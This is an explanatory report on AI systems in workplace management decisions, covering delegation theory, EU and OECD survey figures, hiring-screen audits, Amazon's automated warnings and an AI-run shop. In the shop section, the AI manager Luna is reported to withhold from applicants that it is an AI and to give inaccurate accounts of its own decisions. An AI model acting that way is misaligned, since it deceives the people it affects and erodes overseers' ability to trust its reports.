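# Disclosing When AI Systems Make Management Decisions: What Workers, Boards and Regulators Can Know

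## What does it mean for a firm to delegate a decision to AI?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, in place of a human manager or alongside one. Researchers coined the term in 2015 for the software that assigned rides to Uber and Lyft drivers and rated their work, but it now also covers software used in restaurants, shops and many other workplaces. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses, from allocating work schedules to sanctioning poor performance, and notes that the tools do not always involve AI. A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), warns that ordinary digital tools, such as a chat program that records who is online, can end up being used to manage workers even if they were not designed for it.

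An automated decision system, or ADS, is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a human decision about a person. California's SB 947, a law on the use of such systems at work that takes effect on 1 July 2027, uses nearly the same definition. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), excludes spam filters, calculators and plain databases. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, payroll or scheduling software, rather than only giving advice. For example, an AI agent can send a letter to a worker whose name an ADS has put on a list.

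### Who dismissed the picker?

Suppose an ordinary warehouse uses software to score its pickers, the people who fetch goods from the shelves, on how many items they collect per hour. One picker scores below the threshold three weeks in a row, and the software adds him to a list of people it recommends for dismissal. His manager supervises ninety pickers and has forty minutes to review the list. She reads his score, sees nothing odd and signs his dismissal letter. The letter gives the reason as sustained low productivity and does not mention the software.

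Under the company's rules, the decision to dismiss the worker was the manager's, and she had the authority to keep him. But if the software had listed someone else, she would have signed that person's dismissal letter instead.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, as set out in a job description, a contract or the law. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. Even in firms that use no software, formal and real authority often lie with different people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

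Their explanation is information. In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She could overrule him, but some projects are bad enough that a blind choice would probably be worse than his suggestion. So she approves it. Her expected payoff is

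E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of investigating. The middle term is the rubber stamp, and it takes no laziness to get there: approving is the best thing an uninformed superior can do. The subordinate has real authority whenever he knows and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. Now put the warehouse software in his place. It has a score for every picker, so e is close to 1. If the manager looks properly into one case in ten, the software has real authority over the other nine.

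In the same model, the manager investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, (1 − αe)B. If e is 1 and she expects the software's choice to be worth half as much as her own informed choice, she stands to gain half of B by checking. If she expects it to be worth 95% as much, she stands to gain only a twentieth of B. So the better a system's reputation, the less its users check it and the more real authority it has, whether or not the reputation is accurate. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior with too many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that superiors are more likely to rubber-stamp urgent decisions. These results assume a rational superior, and how real reviewers behave is an empirical question.

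Only part of this theory about people seems to carry over to software. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the classic work on decision rights largely predates modern AI and does not consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. The subordinate in the 1997 theory has a career, perks and a dislike of effort, and much of the theory concerns how to motivate him. None of that applies to a productivity score. The part about information does seem to apply, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends it directly to systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs, which can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The conflict of interest also remains, in a different form. The score counts items per hour, while the firm also cares about breakages, injuries and whether an experienced picker helps the new ones. The more of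 this the score leaves out, the further α falls below 1.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs without the system holding authority in the way a person in a role does. In the warehouse example, people chose items per hour as the measure, set the threshold, and decided that three bad weeks would put a worker on the list. Those people, who may work for the software's vendor, could have had more control over the dismissal than the manager who signed it.

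Delegated decision authority here means real authority over a class of decisions that a firm has passed to an AI system, openly or by habit. The warehouse can therefore have delegated decisions to its software even if nobody there ever chose to let the software make them.

### A scale of delegation

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated the functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For management decisions, four steps are enough. Here is the picker's dismissal at each step.

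1. The system supplies data. The manager opens a dashboard, notices that the picker's rate has dropped, asks him why and weighs his answer. She may still dismiss him.
2. The system recommends. The picker's name arrives on a list with a recommendation to dismiss, and nothing happens until the manager signs. This is the case as first told.
3. The system decides unless a human objects. The software drafts the letter and queues it for Friday at five. The manager can stop it. If she is on holiday, the letter goes out.
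4. The system decides and acts. An AI agent sends the letter, cancels the picker's building pass and instructs payroll to make a final payment. The manager finds out from a log, if she reads it.

Using AI to supply data is often harmless, but Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* that a firm can hand over authority as early as the interpretation and ranking of information. A dashboard that lists pickers from slowest to fastest already directs the manager's attention to the slowest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk at the first level of autonomy, where the machine is supposed to do the least.

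The arrangement in which silence counts as consent closely resembles what Aghion and Tirole, in their 1997 theory, call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards, but doing so is a burden. She then overrules him when the stakes outweigh that burden and lets smaller mistakes stand. In the warehouse, the burden might be having to justify in writing every letter the manager stops, or an awkward conversation with the operations director. If it grows a little, more of the doubtful dismissals go through, although her formal powers have not changed.

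*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver deals with the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry about how to keep those approvals from becoming meaningless. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A firm can restrict a very capable model to supplying data, or let a crude spreadsheet rule dismiss people without human involvement. How advanced a system is, therefore, is a poor guide to how much the firm has delegated to it.

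The hard cases are those in which the system recommends, because the official procedure alone cannot show who holds the real authority. If a manager signs every dismissal letter the system recommends, the dismissals are the same as if the system had decided and acted itself. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none. These cases matter because, according to EPRS, most systems now in use assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions.

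Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. The equivalent for software is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. This rate may need a similar correction, since a vendor can tune a system to recommend only what managers have accepted before.

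Legislators have drawn the line at different points on the scale. SB 947 will forbid a Californian employer to rely "solely" on an ADS for a disciplinary or termination decision, and if the employer "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the output with other information or the underlying data. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as delivery platforms, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect those people, so a system that only recommends can fall under it.

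### Which decisions count as consequential

The decisions that matter most are hiring, pay, shifts, discipline and dismissal, because they change whether a person has work, how much of it, and on what terms. The OECD treats access to work and pay as the more consequential outcomes. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, used the phrase "especially consequential decisions" only for discipline, termination and deactivation (closing a platform worker's account). Nobody needs a notice about each of the thousands of small choices a warehouse system makes a day, such as which aisle a picker should visit next.

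Commercial tools exist for most of these decisions. *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, a note from the law firm Fisher Phillips, mentions software that ranks job applicants, flags employees for discipline, identifies candidates for layoff and sets schedules.

The list should also include larger decisions that don't name individual workers. Suppose a forecasting model recommends cutting the warehouse's wage budget by 10%, and head office accepts. The manager then chooses nine people to dismiss, carefully and without software. The number of dismissals still came from the model, even though a person chose who would lose their job.

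A firm guided only by its own interest may check individual decisions too little. In the 1997 model, the superior's effort depends on B, the decision's value to her. Dismissing one picker matters little to the company but a great deal to the picker, and the formula for the superior's effort includes only the company's stake.

### Five things a firm can disclose

The picker could get an identical letter, signed by the manager, at any of the four steps of the scale. Anyone who wants to know more has to be told, and there are at least five different things they could be told. The warehouse and the figures in the last row are hypothetical.

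| What the firm discloses | What it would say in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| That a system exists | We use software to score pickers. |
| What role it plays | The software recommends dismissals and a manager signs them. |
| How it works | The score is items per hour; three weeks below the threshold put a name on the list. |
| That it was used in a given case | Your dismissal began with this list. |
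| How often it decides across the firm | Managers signed 412 of last year's 415 recommended dismissals. |

A firm can disclose any one of these without disclosing the rest. The picker can read a canteen poster about scoring software and still not know whether the software had anything to do with his letter. Even with a full technical description of the score, he would not know whether anyone ever disagrees with it.

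Workers need to know whether a system was used in their own case, because they can hardly contest a recommendation they have never heard of. They can learn this from a post-use notice, but not from a pre-use notice, which tells people before a decision that a system will play a part. SB 947 requires a post-use notice when an employer has primarily relied on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss someone. The notice must be a separate, plain-language document that states this reliance and confirms that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. To argue that the score was wrong, workers also need some account of how it works, and the law lets them request a description of their own data that went into it.

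A board needs to know how often managers override the software, because directors do not normally review a single picker's dismissal and would not learn much from one file. An override rate below 1%, as in the table, suggests that the company has handed dismissals to its software, regardless of its written policy. The rate is not proof, since managers would also have few objections to a very accurate system, but it gives directors a reason to ask what managers look at before they sign.

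A regulator has to start with the system's role in the decision, because the legal duties depend on it. The Californian notice is due only where the employer "primarily relied" on the system. An employer who describes the software as only a source of data would send no notice, and a labour inspector who cannot test that description cannot tell whether one was due.

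## How much of management is already done by software?

Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish gave algorithmic management its name in their 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The companies' software assigned rides, rated drivers and showed them where demand was high. Drivers used online forums to work out together how the software behaved, and some Uber drivers later went to court to seek an explanation.

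In 2020 Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed the research that had followed, sorted it by three parts of a boss's job, and found that software does each part in two ways. It directs workers by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluates them by recording and rating what they do, and disciplines them by rewarding some and replacing others. These "six Rs" are still in use, for example in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), the study for the European Parliament's research service mentioned earlier. The warehouse software in the example uses three of them when it records the picker's items per hour, rates him against a threshold and proposes replacing him.

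Platforms are still the extreme case of management by software. Three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed for *Algorithmic control* by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen surveillance. Ordinary employers use algorithmic management too, and Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Euronews (2025) that it has existed in some form since the 1990s. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries, found that 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experienced at least one form of it. Those sectors are likely to be heavy users, so the figure is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

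### Four surveys from one year

De Micheli and colleagues compare four surveys carried out in 2024 and designed to measure the whole economy or a large part of it.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey (Eurofound) | Workers in all 27 EU countries | A computer program that monitors their performance, allocates their tasks or determines when they work | 42.3% of workers |
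| Special Eurobarometer 554 (European Commission) | Workers among about 26,000 people in all 27 EU countries | Digital technologies at their workplace for any of six functions, including hiring, scheduling and monitoring | 51.3% of workers |
| ESENER (EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency) | The person who knows most about health and safety at each of 41,458 workplaces with five or more staff, in the EU and three neighbouring countries | Machines, systems or computers that monitor workers or automatically allocate tasks or shifts | 14.5% of EU firms |
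| OECD employer survey | Mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with 20 or more employees, in six countries | Software that partially or fully automates any of 15 management tasks | 90% of firms in the United States, 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 40% in Japan |

The results are hard to reconcile. In Germany, 16.5% of firms use algorithmic management according to ESENER and 78% according to the OECD. In Italy, the figures are 7.7% and 76%. The two surveys of workers also rank countries differently. Denmark has the highest use in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but is below the EU average in the Eurobarometer, at 47%. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that the surveys cannot provide a clear benchmark.

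Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of the 15 tools, including software that only collects data on workers, such as their working hours, without processing it. The OECD attributes its high rates to this broad definition. Its breakdown by type of tool is more useful. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had software to instruct workers and 67% had software to monitor them, but only 35% had software to evaluate them. In the United States, about 90% of firms had each of these three types, and more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software to sanction poor performance, the use closest to the picker's dismissal.

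Many of the workers most affected have office jobs, unlike those in the Uber example. In De Micheli and colleagues' analysis of the Working Conditions Survey, algorithmic management influences the work of 69% of workers in financial services, compared with 24% in agriculture. Among clerical staff, 55% report it, compared with 25% of people in elementary occupations (simple manual jobs).

### Where 42% and 55.5% come from

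The European Parliament called for legislation on algorithmic management in December 2025. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* reported that 42% of EU workers are subject to it and that the share is expected to reach 55.5% within five years. Both figures come from De Micheli and colleagues and need careful interpretation.

The 42.3% is their own calculation from Eurofound's survey. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) has since reported much lower figures from the same survey. A computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. These shares add up to 47%, so the total could be 42.3% only if almost no employees were in more than one group. That seems unlikely, since monitoring and task allocation are common in the same occupations and sectors.

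The reason for the gap is not clear. The cut-off may explain it. Eurofound counts only people who said that a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent (*Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*, 2026), and including weaker answers would raise the total. Or De Micheli and colleagues may have worked from an early release of the data. Eurofound's *A new world of work* describes the three practices as "not that widespread". A survey of more than 70,000 workers in all member states by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found about a quarter under algorithmic management, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. That fits Eurofound's figures better than 42% does.

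The 55.5% is not a forecast in the usual sense, because De Micheli and colleagues did not extrapolate a trend. For each industry they took the three countries with the highest shares and averaged them. They then assumed that every country would close half of its distance to that average. If x is a country's present share in an industry and F is the average of the top three, its future share is

x + ½(F − x)

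For example, if algorithmic management reaches 30% of an industry's workers in one country and an average of 60% in the top three countries, the first country would move to 45%. De Micheli and colleagues describe this as an illustration of how far the practice could spread. They expect the increase within about five years but call the timing highly uncertain. They consider the result conservative because it leaves out any catching up with the United States.

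The reliability of the calculation depends on which countries are chosen as leaders, and the leaders differ between surveys. Denmark is among them in one survey but lags behind in another. Algorithmic management will probably spread, since the OECD found that firms with more of these tools also plan to add more, but 55.5% should not be treated as a prediction.

### Do the systems assist or decide?

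None of these percentages measures how many decisions managers have delegated to software. Two warehouses could use the same scoring software, but one manager might investigate every name on the dismissal list and strike out half of them while the other signs them all. Both managers would give the OECD the same answer, because its question covers software that "partially or fully" automates a task. Company surveys also do not show how many of a firm's workers the software affects. Worker surveys give a better indication of that, but an employee who says that a program determines her hours may not know whether a supervisor approves the rota first.

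In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and more autonomy. Those managers could be using the software to ask better questions, or they could just as well be approving good recommendations without checking them, which is also worthwhile in Aghion and Tirole's model. Their opinions therefore don't show how much of the deciding the software does either. It may be more revealing that 28% of the managers who use these tools saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem in their workplace, and 27% said the same of the difficulty of following the software's logic.

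The most direct statement on who decides comes from Eurofound's *Regulatory responses to algorithmic management in the EU* (2024), which says that the systems companies now use do not fully automate decisions, but assist with them or handle specific situations "in which parameters are predefined". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears as background in a review of national laws, with no count of systems behind it. De Micheli and colleagues make the same point in almost the same words, so the two sources should probably count as one. The exception for predefined parameters is also broad enough to include a system that dismissed people solely for spending three weeks below a threshold.

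It is unclear whether the statement holds for the AI agents of 2026. Eurofound made it in May 2024, and its latest report, published in October 2026, uses data from 2024. De Micheli and colleagues describe agents that could allocate resources and adjust strategies with little human oversight, but only as a possibility, and they don't estimate how many firms use them this way. There is some reason to expect change, since an agent can send the letters itself, while an older scoring program could only produce the list. Firms may still require a human signature on dismissals, if only for legal reasons, while letting agents decide shifts and task assignments by themselves. To find out, researchers would need a survey that covers what happens when nobody responds to the system's proposal.

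### A hiring decision made outside the firm

Records of what a system recommended are much better evidence than survey answers. Researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities analysed such records for about 4.2 million job applications in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The applications came from 3.4 million people and went to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, to screen applicants.

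Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role play the games from how random people in its database play them. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the standard setup, anyone above 0.5 is rated "recommend" and anyone below "do not recommend". On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications.

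The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. The vendor designs the games, trains the model and recommends the cut-off. The employer still has the formal authority to interview anyone. But each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think it very likely that employers rejected the people the model did not recommend, without a human considering them. If so, real authority over that first rejection lay largely with the vendor's model.

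This is an inference, because Bommasani and colleagues did not see how hiring managers used the recommendations. Some clients preferred a display with three or five tiers, and in other research on smaller pools of applicants, recruiters shortlisted some people from the bottom half of a ranking. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes testing a hiring tool from examining the outcomes of the process around it. The audit followed candidates through several stages of recruitment, which can show where people drop out as well as how the software scored them.

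The study's other main finding concerns audits. American regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for "adverse impact". They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. For all of pymetrics' clients combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, which passes with a ratio of 0.90.

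Bommasani and colleagues then applied the same test to each position separately. About 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

Pooling can hide this. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The model for the first job recommends 80 of the white applicants and 50 of the Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.63. The model for the second recommends 40 white and 60 Black applicants. Together they recommend 120 white and 110 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.92, so the pooled audit finds nothing wrong, even though the second model's results do nothing for a Black applicant who wanted the first job.

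Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify its test. The count is also incomplete because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where too few people had reported their race. They expect their figures to understate the problem. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and warn that the official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

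When employers use the same vendor, decisions that look independent are also linked. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every position rejected the average 41.8% and the decisions were independent, the share would be about 3%. This is a rough estimate, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found more applicants rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Part of the reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can count against the same person at several companies. In a few cases, different employers shared the same model.

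For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Blanket rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks from employers, but it suggests that sharing a vendor makes a difference. Applicants rejected by several companies have no way to tell that one vendor's software produced all the rejections. The companies can't tell either, because each has only its own applicants' results.

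### How many workers know?

Managers and unions describe workers' knowledge of these systems differently. In the OECD survey, almost two-thirds of managers said their firms consult workers or their representatives about the software. At most 27% can have reported that workers were unaware of it, since this was not among the three most common of the five problems the survey asked about. The trade union official Tea Jarc told Euronews that companies introduce such tools without telling unions or workers. Euronews also reported figures from the union federation UNI Europa showing that only 23 agreements across Europe mention algorithmic management.

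De Micheli and colleagues mostly agree with the unions. They report that many managers believe their employees are well aware of the tools, while surveys of workers suggest that a substantial number are not. The size of this gap can't be worked out by comparing surveys of firms with surveys of workers. In France, 81% of firms in the OECD survey had at least one tool, while 37% of workers in the Working Conditions Survey said that a program monitored or directed them. But a firm may use a tool on only some of its staff, and the OECD asked about many more kinds of software. ESENER, which also surveyed firms, found that only 19.9% of French firms used algorithmic management, which is lower than the workers' figure.

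The Eurobarometer asked workers about this more directly, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), covers both their awareness of digital technologies at work and what their employers told them. But people can only report software they have noticed, so a survey of workers alone will miss the best-hidden systems. Workers like the picker may also know that software scores them but not that it recommends dismissals.

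Asking managers and workers at the same firms about the same decisions would give a better estimate. ESENER comes closest, because in some workplaces it includes interviews with a workers' representative as well as the person responsible for health and safety.

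## If a human signs off, who made the decision?

Many employers that use software to make decisions about people keep a human in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. It is much harder to find out how much the reviewers at the other companies influence the result. Enough is public about dismissals at two workplaces, an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore and a small shop in San Francisco, to ask who decided.

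### Amazon's two descriptions of one system

On 4 September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse who had complained about his dismissal. The lawyer said that Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" about quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". The Verge obtained the letter and published it the following April, in Lecher's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019). According to CBS News, Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in a little over a year, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

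Amazon then denied that it dismisses people this way. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on California's new law, quotes a spokesperson who called it "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". The company also told The Verge that supervisors can override the process.

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the lawyer described what happens when no manager objects, while the spokesperson described what a manager is allowed to do. KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, described the process. The system records "time off task" and triggers a warning when a worker misses a productivity target or leaves a station without explanation. Managers ask workers every day about absences, such as bathroom breaks, and can stop the warning if they accept the worker's answer. After several warnings, the system fires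 the worker. This is the third step on the scale of delegation in the first section, where the system decides unless a human objects.

The two descriptions also served different purposes. An employer accused of punishing a worker for organising benefits from saying that no supervisor chose him, but the same statement is embarrassing in a newspaper story about robots firing people. The labour board's docket, NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), lists a complaint from Baltimore about "concerted activity" (workers acting together), which fits the letter's place and date. If the letter was about this case, the board did not rule on either description, because it approved the complaint's withdrawal nine days after the lawyer wrote.

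The most useful figure would be the share of warnings that managers cancelled. If it was a third, the system was mainly flagging cases for managers to decide, but if it was one in a thousand, the system was in effect dismissing people. It would also help to know whether managers could stop the final step as well as the warnings. Amazon's reply concerned the power to override, which could exist without anyone using it.

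Some of the authority lay outside the warehouse. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon said in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period. No supervisor on the floor can make a change like that, and it can alter who gets a warning in every warehouse at once.

### The shop that Luna manages

Andon Market is a gift and book shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer.

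Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes told them it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because that would "likely deter good applicants". An ordinary employer has the same motive for silence, but here the agent itself seems to have chosen to stay silent, which is new. A firm that delegates hiring may also delegate the decision about what to tell applicants, and can then fail to inform them even though no manager decided to hide anything.

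Within two weeks of the opening, readers of the online forum Hacker News were discussing the shop, and one asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made and which the AI had. Luna replied publicly in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, and that no human had approved in advance that week's orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, it told "the Board". It said it could "technically" fire people but would not do so lightly. The post contains no logs. Luna instead proposed asking whether it "owns the outcomes", and answered yes.

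That answer doesn't help much, because Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so it bears the losses whoever chose the seafood. Luna's accounts of its own work are also unreliable. Moneywise reports that Luna told NBC in an interview why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed a correction minutes later: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Luna's list of unapproved decisions may well be accurate, but a reader can't check it without the logs.

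### Who fired the late worker?

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the staff handbook, which required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. The sequence below combines accounts from The Next Web, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* and Pirate Wires (2026).

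| What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance policy | Luna |
| Let the lateness continue after the handbook had disappeared from its memory | Luna |
| Told Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit" | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Pointed out that the worker had already received warnings | Andon Labs staff |
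| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and approved it | Andon Labs staff |
| Told the worker, because Luna thought a conversation would be best | Andon Labs staff |

It is reasonable to say that the AI fired this worker. The policy and the recommendation both came from Luna. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the lab would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that it did not consider this one either. By that standard, the reviewers checked whether the dismissal was acceptable, not whether it was the best choice. A second formal warning would also have been acceptable, so they would presumably have approved that too. Andon Labs wrote that it had not been sure current models would make such a decision, which suggests that the outcome was not settled in advance.

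It is just as reasonable to say that humans fired the worker. Andon Labs was the employer, raised the matter after Luna had dropped it, and asked a leading question about whether the worker was the right fit. When Luna chose a warning, staff gave it another fact and it changed its recommendation. Petersson thought a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier, so the staff may have had their own view before they asked. They also knew more than Luna because they remembered the handbook, and in Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior who has more information than the subordinate does not need to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposals.

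News reports leave some doubt about the fact that changed the recommendation. The Next Web reports that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training, while The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness.

The company's public statements do not settle who made the decision. In June, Petersson described Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). The same article quotes the company's promise at the shop's launch that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The dismissal fits that promise better than it fits Petersson's description. In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the title of one entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, attributes the firing to the AI, but the entry's explanation mentions human intervention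 in the final decision. An AI wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

What would Andon Labs have done if Luna had insisted on a warning? Nobody could find out with a human manager, but an AI agent can be run through the same situation again. Andon Labs did this with other models and said the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. The outcome therefore depended partly on the model. A more useful test would keep Luna's model and remove the staff's question about the worker's fit. If Luna still recommended dismissal in most of a hundred runs, the case for calling it Luna's decision would be much stronger.

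This dismissal and the picker's dismissal in the first section would look the same on an official form, as an AI recommendation that a human approved. But in the warehouse, the software supplied the reason and the manager added a signature. The AI in the shop based its recommendation largely on reasons that humans had supplied, so people at Andon Labs probably had much more real authority than the warehouse manager did. Outsiders can compare the two cases only because Andon Labs published a detailed account, which few employers would do for a single dismissal.

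### What people do with an AI's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without giving enough weight to other information. It matters for the law as well as accuracy, because a rule that covers only fully automated decisions may stop applying once a person approves them. SmarterArticles traces this concern to the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 called processes that include humans only as a rubber stamp "quasi-automation". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of some dismissals was little more than symbolic.

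Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested how far people follow biased hiring advice. Their analysis covers 528 people in the United States, who acted as recruiters for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant read five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore chose both candidates from one group and one from the other.

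Participants first did this without AI. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. The advice was balanced in one round, moderately biased in another and completely biased in the remaining one. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of how three real language models ranked such résumés. The results for the well-paid jobs were as follows.

| The AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
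|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted a little only when it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Hiring experience made no significant difference. Even among people who called the AI's recommendations poor, complete bias towards non-white candidates lowered the chance of favouring white candidates for a well-paid job by about 45 percentage points.

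Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious bias before choosing candidates. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to pick those who did not fit racial stereotypes. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, depending on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so it would be premature for an employer to rely on such a test.

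The participants were online volunteers, paid $8.65 each, with nothing at stake in the hiring. A more important limitation is that the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore mainly shows how people break ties. That is still worrying, because each choice looks reasonable by itself and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up many choices. But the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a manager would sign a dismissal letter when the file shows that the picker's scanner was broken.

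Professionals may not do much better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could accept its inconsistent advice. Workload probably contributes. According to SmarterArticles, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of automation research found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once, and a manager supervising ninety pickers works that way every day.

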